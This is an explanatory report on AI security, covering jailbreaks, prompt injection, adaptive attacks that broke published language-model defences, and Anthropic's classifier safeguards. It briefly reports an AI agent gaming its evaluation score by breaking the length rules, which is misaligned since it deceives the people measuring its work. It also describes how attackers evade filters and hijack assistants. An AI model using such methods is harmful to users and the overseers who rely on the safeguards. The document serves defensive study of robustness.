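# Are current AI systems secure enough, and will safety research keep making them safer?

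## What the claim says and what would count as secure enough

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from large collections of text, and can then answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out tasks for users. Some of what they learn could help one person harm another, so developers add *safeguards*, which are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help. These include training a chatbot to refuse questions about making nerve gas, as well as filters, monitoring and account bans. AI security is the study of how well safeguards work against people trying to defeat them.

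A common reassurance about AI is that existing systems are already secure enough and that research will keep making them more secure. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and co-founder of the research group Google Brain, made both claims in a post on X in December 2023. "Our systems are quite safe", he wrote, and as safety research progresses "the tech will become even safer", as Thubron reported in *Google Brain co-founder tests AI doomsday threat*. These claims are easy to agree with, partly because Ng doesn't name an attacker, a particular harm or a date in the post.

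### The present and the trend

The statement about the present describes a level, and the statement about research describes a direction. Either can hold while the other fails.

A system can be improving and still be breakable. 0DIN, a bug-bounty firm (it collects security flaws that outside researchers find), keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that 130 jailbreaks worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. The downward trend is clear enough, although a suspension of access cut the Fable 5 test short and 0DIN expects that count to rise. Even with 11, Fable 5 is still breakable, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak that works.

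Conversely, a safe system can become dangerous without any safeguard getting weaker, because the model behind the safeguards has become more capable. Much of the calm of 2023 rested on what models could not do. In his letter *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, Ng wrote that he had seen no evidence that AI had a huge effect on how efficiently someone could carry out a whole bioweapon attack, from planning to launch. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) would class that as an "inability" argument, in which the system is harmless because it lacks the skill. In a "control" argument, the system may have the skill, but the measures around it prevent harm. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and xAI all now say that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and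 point to safeguards in response. The same post finds the public evidence for those safeguards decent at OpenAI and Anthropic and very thin at DeepMind. So "our systems are quite safe" could be true both in 2023 and now, but for completely different reasons.

Each statement also has weaker and stronger versions. The weakest version of the one about the present is that an ordinary user with an ordinary question will rarely get a dangerous answer. The strongest is that a funded team of experts with months to spend could not get seriously harmful help from any leading model. The statement about research ranges from saying that attacks will take more effort to saying that they will stop working. A version in between probably matters more in practice than either: the effort an attack takes will grow faster than the value of what the attacker gets from it. If a jailbreak takes ten times as much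 effort but the jailbroken model is a hundred times as useful to a criminal, the defender is worse off.

Ng's claim about the present is modest and fairly careful. In his statement to a US Senate forum, *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, he credits current systems with avoiding accidental harms, "as opposed to malicious, expert adversary directed harms". He took the distinction from an essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, whose title states its thesis. A news story about an expert jailbreak therefore doesn't refute Ng's claim, and the claim isn't evidence that models withstand experts.

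Bolder versions of the claim appear mostly in the writings of people who reject them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, describe "denialists" who may argue that the chance of harm is negligible and that rapid advances in AI will reduce it further. An earlier survey by Yampolskiy (2021), also titled *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists the objections that ordinary AI research will solve the problem as a by-product, and that the many smart people already working on safety will take care of it. He answers the by-product objection by saying that the same reasoning would apply to cybersecurity, which never gets completely solved. That is true, but people still bank online. His reply counts against the claim that attacks will stop working, but not against the weaker claim that they will get harder.

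Nobody appears to defend the strongest version of the claim, that attacks stop working, and the current disagreement is over the weaker versions. Anthropic, which develops one of the most heavily defended models on the market, says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that making any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible" and that it aims to make jailbreaks costly and laborious. Xander Davies, whose job at the UK government's AI Security Institute is to attack such models, reported progress in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) but said the field is "a long way from cracking it" where adversaries are dedicated.

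### Misuse, hijacking and accident

People use the word "unsafe" for three failures that have different culprits and need different remedies.

In misuse, the user is the adversary. A *jailbreak* is an input written by the user that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent, such as a request for password-stealing software written as a scene from a novel. A *universal jailbreak* is one technique that works across a range of harmful requests, such as a single opening passage that gets the model to answer questions about explosives, poisons and malware. Testers set different thresholds for how wide the range must be, so their counts of universal jailbreaks may not be comparable.

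In hijacking, the user is the victim. *Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system follows them against its user's wishes. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, one message contains an instruction in white text on a white background, and the assistant follows it and forwards the inbox to a stranger. Refusal training is not much use here, because forwarding email is a harmless task and the problem is that the instruction didn't come from the user.

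An accident involves no adversary. Clymer and colleagues use "black swans" for inputs that make a system misbehave catastrophically and are rare enough to escape testing but common enough to turn up in use. They distinguish these from "distribution shift", in which the conditions of use differ from the conditions of testing. A self-driving car that has only driven on dry roads and then meets an overturned lorry in the snow has both problems. An *adversarial example* can look just like an accident, but it is an input that someone has slightly altered on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. For example, someone might place a few stickers on a stop sign so that a car's software reads it as a speed limit.

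Ng's best-known test mainly concerns accidents. He gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a function that would supposedly start a global thermonuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and mentioned that humans are the biggest cause of them. Across many variations of the prompt, GPT-4 never called the function and instead proposed measures such as a publicity campaign. This is some evidence that a badly worded goal does not lead directly to catastrophe. It is little evidence about a skilled user who wants harmful help, and none about the poisoned email.

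*Robustness* is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when someone tries to make it fail. For example, a robust spam filter still catches "free money" when it is spelled "fr3e m0ney". A *safety classifier* is a separate, usually smaller model that screens inputs, outputs or internal signals and blocks suspected misuse, such as a request to a chatbot that looks like an order for ransomware. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a margin of error, so some honest programmers get refused. *Defence in depth* means layering several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker has to get past all of them, as a bank does with a guard, a locked door and a safe. Users can remove these safeguards from an *open-weight model*, which is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A hobbyist can run one on his own computer without the classifier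 and retrain it until it no longer refuses.

### Secure against whom, and against what

Safety engineers have a rough equation for this, which Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, carry over to AI:

Risk = Vulnerability × Exposure × Hazard

The multiplication sign only means that the factors interact, and the formula isn't meant for calculating with actual numbers. Hazard is how severe and common the source of danger is, exposure is how much people or property come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. In the paper's example of a car crash, driving slower lowers the hazard, choosing less dangerous roads lowers the exposure, and wearing a seatbelt lowers the vulnerability.

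For a jailbreak, hazard can mean what the model could help someone do, exposure how many people can use it, and vulnerability how easily its safeguards fail. A model that is easy to jailbreak is still a small risk if it knows nothing beyond school chemistry, though people who call a model secure usually have only vulnerability in mind. Anthropic traded exposure against vulnerability in its June 2026 releases of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards, so it had high exposure but low vulnerability. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners.

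Hendrycks and Mazeika also divide the whole product by the ability to cope afterwards. This affects the result a lot, because a person can change a leaked password in a minute but nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading.

How vulnerable a system is depends on who is attacking it. Anthropic's draft guidance on grading jailbreaks separates skill in the harmful field from skill at manipulating language models. A trained biologist may not know how to get around a classifier, and a skilled jailbreaker may be unable to tell a working laboratory protocol from nonsense. Budget also matters, because safeguards that stop a teenager with a free afternoon may fail against a criminal group that can pay both kinds of expert for six months.

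How much vulnerability is tolerable depends on the harm that could result. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators accept lower probabilities for more severe outcomes, and cite civil aviation's risk matrix, which combines five levels of likelihood with five of severity. They define a "safety case" as a structured argument that a system's probability of causing a catastrophe, in a stated setting and over a stated period, is below some threshold such as 0.1%. Extending the period requires a new assessment. *AI safety is not a model property* also emphasizes the setting, and concludes that safety "has to be much broader than looking at models alone". It allows exceptions such as AI-made child sexual abuse material, where the output is itself the harm, whatever anyone does with it.

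"Secure enough" can't be tested until someone specifies the attacker, the harm, the period and the acceptable risk. One testable version would be that, over the next year, a hobbyist with no biological training who spends a weekend trying has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting usable weapons advice from a particular AI service.

### Many attempts at a small chance

Attackers seldom stop after one try. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds of the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so the chance of at least one success is

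1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts, an attacker who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting past it at least once. If it blocks 99.9%, he needs about a thousand tries for the same chance. Engineers call this adding a "nine" of reliability. Whether an extra nine matters depends on how much time or money each try takes. If each one takes an expert an hour, the average time per success goes from a hundred hours to a thousand, which would put off nearly everyone. If a script makes each try for one cent, the average cost of a success rises only from one dollar to ten. Account bans also help, by limiting the number of tries. At 1% per try, an attacker who loses his account after ten tries has had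 about a 10% chance of success instead of 63%.

By the same formula, a run of failures proves little. If the true success rate were as high as 9.5%, thirty attempts would still all fail about one time in twenty. Ng described his attempts to get GPT-4 to end the world as "numerous" but did not publish the number. He would have needed about three hundred, all of them failures, to exclude a 1% success rate with the same confidence.

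The formula's weakest assumption is that attempts are independent. An attacker who pastes the same prompt into the same filter a hundred times may get the same refusal every time, in which case the formula overstates his chance of success. More often the formula understates it, because a human attacker learns from each refusal, so his chance of success per attempt, p, rises.

A reusable jailbreak breaks the assumption. Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a "recipe" for getting harmful and accurate information consistently, over the many exchanges that a serious project needs. Suppose a project needs 50 harmful answers from a model that gives one in every 100 attempts. If each answer has to be obtained separately, the project takes about 5,000 attempts. If the first success yields a recipe that then works every time, the project takes about 100 attempts to find the recipe and 49 more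 to use it. The next person, who reads the recipe on a forum, needs only 50. From then on, p is close to 1 for everyone who has the recipe, until the developer finds out and blocks it.

Layered safeguards add less protection when the same attacks can get past every layer. Three layers that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a thousand if their failures are independent, but still one in ten if the attacks that get past one layer, such as those using a particular disguise, get past all three.

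### Four ways of measuring

Most evidence on these questions comes from *red-teaming*, which means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. For example, a company might pay outside hackers to spend a week trying to make its chatbot write malware before customers get it. Red-teamers most readily report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that succeed under a stated test. If six of 200 attempts succeed, the rate is 3%.

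The words "under a stated test" are the most important part of the claim, because the result depends heavily on whether the attacks are static or adaptive. A *static attack* is fixed in advance and does not change in response to the target, such as a list of a thousand old jailbreaks pasted into every new model. An *adaptive attack* is designed against a particular defence and adjusted as the target responds, like a burglar who studies one lock and files the key a little after each try. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested the two models with four families of automated attacks, covering 7,826 harmful requests, and used a panel of three judge models to recheck every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Static disguises had almost stopped working, and most of the attacks that still succeeded were adaptive. A tester who had used only the disguises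 would have measured a success rate near zero. 0DIN's falling count deserves some of the same caution, since a catalogue contains only techniques that somebody has already found.

Davies prefers to measure security in expert hours, the time a skilled team needs to find a jailbreak, though he calls this "a pretty rough metric". It captures effort, which a success rate leaves out, but it is based on one unusually good team that keeps getting better. A result of seven hours may therefore reflect a different level of defence from one year to another.

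Measuring security in dollars per jailbreak makes it possible to compare human labour with automated search, and to compare the cost of an attack with what the attacker hopes to gain. A cost of five thousand dollars would deter a prankster but would hardly matter to a ransomware gang. The cost per jailbreak falls when computing gets cheaper, and falls much further when the buyers of a reusable method share the cost of developing it.

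Severity, unlike these three measures, distinguishes a jailbreak that produces insults from one that produces a working cyberattack. It measures how much the result adds to what an attacker can do with the tools he already has. On the four-part scale that Anthropic has drafted for cyber jailbreaks, a technique that adds nothing to those tools rates as informational, even if it works reliably.

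## Published defences that were later broken

Researchers have been proposing defences for machine-learning systems, and breaking each other's, for more than a decade. The early work was mostly on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "horse" and "truck". Later work on language models repeated much of this history, including mistakes that image researchers had already learned to avoid.

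### Image classifiers

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that image classifiers could be made to misclassify pictures by changes too slight for a person to notice. Pictures altered in this way are called adversarial examples. A classifier is a long formula that turns a picture's colour values into a score for each category, so one can calculate how raising each value slightly would change the classifier's error. The list of these sensitivities is the *gradient*. Developers use the same kind of calculation during training to adjust the classifier's internal numbers (its parameters) so that the error falls, whereas an attacker adjusts the picture so that the error rises. Each change is tiny, but even a thumbnail has thousands of colour values, and the effects add up when the attacker changes all of them in the harmful direction at once.

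The defence that has lasted best is *adversarial training*, which means training the classifier on attacked pictures. Madry and colleagues gave it its standard form in 2017. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it as

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ∈S) L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, θ is the classifier's parameters and δ is a change to the picture. L measures how wrong the classifier's answer f_θ(x + δ) is, and E is the average over all pictures. S is the set of changes the attacker may make. In the usual test, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

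The inner maximum in the formula represents the attacker's search for the permitted alteration that makes the classifier most wrong. The outer minimum represents the developer's search for parameters that keep the average error low under such attacks. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so developers approximate it, typically by taking ten small steps along the gradient and, after each step, pulling back any colour value that has moved more than 8. They repeat this for every picture throughout training, always against the current classifier. The defence therefore includes an adaptive attack, which is also why it requires so much computation.

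Many rival defences took less computation and seemed to work better. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that most of those they examined only hid the gradient. For example, a defence might round every colour value to one of a few levels before passing the picture to the classifier. A slight change to a value then usually has no effect, so the calculated gradient is zero and an attack that follows it fails. The pictures that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker can find them by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.

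RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now runs the same four strong attacks on every defence submitted to it. It records each defence's robust accuracy, which is the share of pictures a classifier still gets right after the attacks have altered them to cause mistakes, and lowers that figure when somebody finds a better attack. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten categories.

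| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues (published 2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Defence research has made these systems much more robust, but progress has been slow. The 2024 classifier still led the leaderboard in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. The classifier gets about one in four attacked pictures wrong, on a problem its developers call a "toy".

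Defences also make classifiers less accurate on images that nobody has tampered with. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended classifiers with undefended ones and reports a best undefended accuracy of 99.5% on CIFAR-10. The most robust classifier makes about twelve times as many mistakes on untampered images as the best undefended one.

More computing power alone won't close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained classifiers of many sizes, fitted curves to the results, and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end chips. Part of the shortfall comes from the test itself. From a small study with human volunteers, the researchers estimated that about one attacked picture in ten no longer matches its original label, so people also score around 90%.

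Four published defences at the bottom of the leaderboard have robust accuracy between 0% and 1.35%, and two of them appeared at leading conferences. Near the top, the add-on MeanSparse raised the 2024 classifier's robust accuracy to 75.28% under the standard attacks, which would have been a record. An attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the same classifier's accuracy without the add-on.

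By 2020 most researchers in the field accepted that they had to test defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then broke 13 recent defences from top conferences, even though their developers had tried to test them this way. The researchers who build a defence may not be the best people to try to break it.

### Go programs

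A similar thing happened in the board game Go, where the best programs are far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) described an attack on KataGo, one of the strongest. The attack works because KataGo fails to detect when stones arranged in a ring are in danger. One of the researchers learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

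KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its practice games from these positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more variations. The retrained program defended well against the original attacker.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) then reported new attackers trained against the improved versions. One used a different trick, in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones, and won 91% of games against the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023 when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. This trick works less well when KataGo searches many more positions, whereas the ring attack worked even at ten million. The defence therefore helped somewhat, but a human expert can still reproduce the new attacks.

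Go is a fairly favourable case for a defender because the rules never change, the board is small, and the program can play millions of practice games. Even so, training on known attacks left others that a new attacker could find.

### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this kind on language models. Its fourteen authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked four types of recent defence against jailbreaks and prompt injections, 12 defences in total.

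Prompting defences add text around the model's input. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special symbols and tells the model to pay attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. RPO, which is aimed at jailbreaks, adds a passage that an algorithm has tuned against known attacks.

Training defences change the model itself by training it further on examples of attacks. The three in the study are Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign.

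Filtering defences are safety classifiers placed before or after the model. The study covers four: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

Secret-knowledge defences depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel prompts a checking model to repeat a secret word and ignore the untrusted text. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has probably hijacked it. MELON runs an assistant twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one the second time. If the assistant tries to send the same email both times, the instruction to send it must have come from the untrusted text.

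All the attacks repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores each by how close it came to working, selects the best ones, and updates his method of writing new ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods carry over the technique from image attacks. They remain unreliable for text, because nobody can change a word by 1%, and the team used them only against RPO.
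- In reinforcement learning, a language model writes the attacks, and training shifts its parameters towards whatever scored well.
- In evolutionary search, a language model writes variations on the best attempts so far and a second model grades the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 tries.
- More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Attack success rates near zero were originally reported for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. RPO failed in 98% of cases, and Circuit Breakers and StruQ failed in every case tested. The reported success rate against Meta SecAlign was 2% for a fixed set of attacks, but attacks using evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time. Attackers could switch a model protected by Data Sentinel from the user's task to their own about as easily as an undefended one.

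The team tested the other seven on AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an assistant handles email, calendars and messages. These are the results when the assistant was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
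| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The last column matters most to anyone who measures security by the effort an attack takes. Spotlighting raised the number of tries an attacker needed from 13 to 14. PIGuard did best, raising it to 46 and stopping the attack altogether in more than a quarter of cases. But it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed from 74% to 39%, a drop few companies would accept in a product.

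The results were more mixed with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini as the assistant. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Protect AI's detector seemed to raise the success rate slightly, to 81%. The search results vary considerably between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. A bigger budget would probably raise all these rates, according to the paper.

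The human contestants did better than the machines, beating every challenge without being told which defences they might be facing. On the 29 scenarios that both groups attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the evolutionary search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because their result combines many contestants' attempts and the search had only one run. But the best single contestant who tried all 29 still did better than the search, succeeding in 75%.

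In the contest, MELON blocked most attacks but not all of them. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of the contestants' submissions succeeded without the defence and 0.4% with it, a reduction of more than 95%. At that rate, an attacker still succeeds after about 250 tries on average, which would take one person a week of tedious work but a crowd or a script very little effort.

An earlier, smaller study had similar results. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences against prompt injection on two small models, using 100 test cases. Adaptive attacks beat every defence more than half the time. With no defence, one of the models, built on Llama 3, had followed the injected instructions in only 9% of cases under ordinary attack, far less often than it did under adaptive attack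 with a defence in place.

The study shows how attackers can adapt to particular defences. Against a detector, Zhan and colleagues tuned their text so that the assistant would obey it and the detector would pass it as harmless. The share of attacks that one detector caught fell from 61% to 1% for one of the models and 10% for the other. Another defence blocks text that looks like gibberish, which automated attacks often produce, so they switched to a method that writes readable text. A third rewords all incoming text to scramble any carefully tuned string, so they tuned a string that would turn into a working attack after the rewording.

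The researchers had full access to the models' parameters, and the models were small by commercial standards, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Those are good reasons to doubt that the exact percentages would carry over to a commercial assistant. But the teams in the two studies used different techniques and both broke Protect AI's detector and the sandwich method, so these two failures probably don't depend on one team's set-up.

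### Why the first tests misled

Many of the original tests used a fixed list of old attacks. Developers often consult such lists while building a defence, and a model trained to resist a certain style of attack will do well on more attacks of that style. This would be a minor fault in most of machine learning, where new data usually resembles old data, but an attacker looks for whatever the list left out.

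A fixed list of attacks can also be too weak to show whether a defence works. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no defence at all, so anyone testing a useless defence on that model this way could have truthfully reported an attack success rate of zero. The adaptive search succeeded against the same undefended model three times out of four.

Other tests used attacks that search for weaknesses, but ran them unmodified and with little computing time. One popular method makes 500 rounds of 512 queries each to tune a sentence-length string. This is slow, and cutting it short makes almost any defence look good. The method also does nothing to get around a particular filter unless someone rewrites it to do so.

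Scoring errors can make a defence look weaker or stronger than it is, so a high reported attack success rate is as doubtful as a low one if nobody has read the outputs. Testers often use another model to judge whether an attack worked, and the attack can fool that model too. When Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ, their reinforcement-learning attacker earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defence. The team then checked all its successful attacks by hand.

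Even when a careful test fails to break a defence, a more skilled tester might succeed, and one success is enough to show that the defence can be broken. This is why a single paper of attacks could overturn the results of a dozen papers of defences.

### AI agents that devise attacks

Adaptive attacks used to require an expert. Tramer and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such attacks "cannot be automated" and always need careful tuning to the defence. This slightly reassured defenders, since few people have the skill.

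*Claudini* (2026) reports an experiment that weakens this reassurance. The researchers gave an AI agent, mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, more than 30 published algorithms that search for jailbreaks, along with a program that scored new ones. The agent tried to write a better algorithm, tested it, studied the result and tried again, around a hundred times, with almost no human involvement.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a filter model from OpenAI that judges whether a message breaks a written policy. The researchers tested it with 40 harmful questions that the agent had not seen, all about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing algorithm got 48% of them past the filter, and the agent's best one got 80%. The model behind the filter may still refuse questions that get through.

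The other target was the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, one of the 12 defences above. The agent's algorithm succeeded in 100% of cases, compared with 82% for the best older algorithm after automatic tuning. The task was easy, because the attacker only had to make the model print the word "Hacked". More surprisingly, the agent had never worked on this model. It had developed the algorithm by trying to make smaller, unrelated models produce random strings of text.

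Most of the agent's progress came from combining published ideas and adjusting their settings, and it did far worse when the researchers took away the library of earlier attacks. In one run it ran out of legitimate improvements and began gaming the score, for example by using longer strings than the rules allowed. The attacks need a copy of the model's parameters, so they don't work directly on a model that a company keeps on its own servers.

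Still, recombining known ideas is also a large part of what human attackers do. If an agent can do it over a weekend, the price of an adaptive attack falls from an expert's wages to a computing bill. Defenders can run the same agents before they publish, and *Claudini* recommends this as the minimum test for any new defence. Such a test would probably have caught many of the failures described above. It would stop people from relying on weak defences, though it would not make those defences stronger.

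### From prototypes to products

None of this shows directly that a commercial chatbot is easy to break. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence by itself, whereas companies use several together. They set no limit on the attacker's computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power it would take. When they tested a filter, they also let the attacker see its confidence score after each try, which helps the attacker a great deal. A company can hide that score and close an account that sends forty suspicious messages in a row.

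However, the gap between prototype and product is smaller than this suggests. Model Armor is a commercial Google service, and most of the assistants in the study ran on commercial models. The attack on MELON succeeded in 76% of cases on one model when the attacker knew nothing about how the defence worked, and in 95% when the attacker knew everything about it, so secrecy helped only a little. The study also reports that its attacks still got through when several guardrails were combined.

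Account bans work better against jailbreaks than against prompt injection. A jailbreaker has to make attempts on the company's own service, where the company can watch them. Someone who wants to hijack other people's assistants can test attacks on their own similar assistant until one works, then send it to the victim in a single email, so the victim's provider sees only one attempt.

The broken prototypes do support a narrower conclusion about products. If few attacks from a fixed list succeed, that is very weak evidence of security, whoever reports it. Nasr and colleagues include the report xAI published with its Grok 4 model among the evaluations that rely on such lists. How well layered safeguards in production hold up is a separate question that requires testing the real systems with adaptive attacks.

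### What has held up

Defenders of the research programme reasonably reply that security fields learn by publishing successful attacks. People trust modern encryption largely because thousands of experts have tried publicly to break it and failed. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their methods, but argue that keeping quiet would be more dangerous because companies would keep installing defences that only look secure.

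The history of image classifiers supports this reply. Attacks in 2018 broke the defences that hid the gradient, but adversarial training held up. Researchers then worked on improving it, and robust accuracy rose from 44% to 74%. The classifier that Madry and colleagues built has also held up, since the 44% is its accuracy under attacks that other researchers developed years later.

But researchers can also forget earlier lessons. The warnings about static attacks were well known by 2018, yet people were still publishing defences tested on static attacks in 2025. Nasr and colleagues judge that, in this respect, the testing of language-model defences is "strictly worse" than the testing of image defences was a decade ago. The learning described in the reply does happen, but it is slower and less reliable than it sounds, and users may depend on the weak defences in the meantime.

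A few defences come with a mathematical proof. RobustBench lists a small classifier from 2020 whose developers can prove that no permitted alteration changes its correct answer on 32.24% of the test pictures. The best known attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, so better ones could lower it by at most another 0.4 percentage points. However, its accuracy on unaltered pictures is only 44.73%, less than half that of an undefended classifier. The proof also covers only alterations of up to 8 steps per colour value. It is hard to see what the equivalent limit would be for language, where an attacker can completely reword a request and keep its meaning.

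None of the language-model defences in these two studies withstood adaptive attack, though PIGuard and MELON made it noticeably harder in some settings. Nasr and colleagues left out one family of designs, which includes CaMeL, because their attack would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. In these designs the assistant settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text, so a malicious email can't add a step. This also means the assistant can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what the email says, such as "read this message and do what my boss asks".

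## Classifier safeguards on Claude models, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's work on safety classifiers is probably the best evidence of steady improvement in a commercial product. Since early 2025, the company has paid outsiders to attack the classifiers for its Claude models, published many of the results, and rebuilt the classifiers to address the weaknesses found. They mainly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so blocking those requests wouldn't mean that Claude resists other harmful requests equally well.

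### How the classifiers work

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first version, which takes three steps to build.

Staff start by writing a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of what the classifiers should block and what they should allow. The one for chemical weapons blocks advice on acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, among other things, and allows explanations of school chemistry and household products. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but blocking recipes for mustard gas. The list of permitted topics is meant to stop the classifiers from blocking everything that sounds related to chemistry.

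Next, a language model without refusal training writes questions on the topics in the constitution, then both harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate these examples, reword them and put them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model creates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The researchers add ordinary harmless questions so that the classifiers also learn to recognize normal use.

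Finally, the researchers train two classifiers on this material, both of them language models themselves. The input classifier reads the user's message. The output classifier reads Claude's answer while Claude is still writing it, and produces a new score after every token, which is a word or part of a word. If t₁, t₂, … are the tokens of the answer, the score after k tokens is an estimate of

P(the complete answer is harmful | t₁, …, t_k)

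The system cuts the answer off as soon as this estimate passes a threshold, so users can read the answer as it appears instead of waiting for a check at the end.

The output classifier has no access to the question. An attacker could exploit this by asking for the answer in code, so the researchers trained the input classifier to block such requests. Later attacks showed that this worked only partly.

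Classifiers built from written rules are fairly easy to revise. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier whose safety margin was so wide that it blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic then rewrote the rules, called a constitution, and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), about 85% fewer biology questions are now diverted to a less capable model.

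### Three tests of the first version

Anthropic began with a bug bounty that offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. It invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted had answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Nine had answers to more than six questions at that level. At full detail, the most successful participant got six answers across all attempts.

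One report looked at first like a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had worked, but a programming error in the software around it let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a response.

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic set a universal jailbreak as the goal, because a technique that works on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Whether he is right depends on the attacker. Someone who can already do most of the work may need only one answer, but partial success is worth much less to a novice, who needs help at nearly every step and can't tell which answers are wrong. If a novice has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, but only as an illustration.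 A real attacker could fill some of the gaps from a textbook.

The more serious problem with the bounty result is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Blocking every jailbreak is much easier for a system that also refuses that much ordinary traffic.

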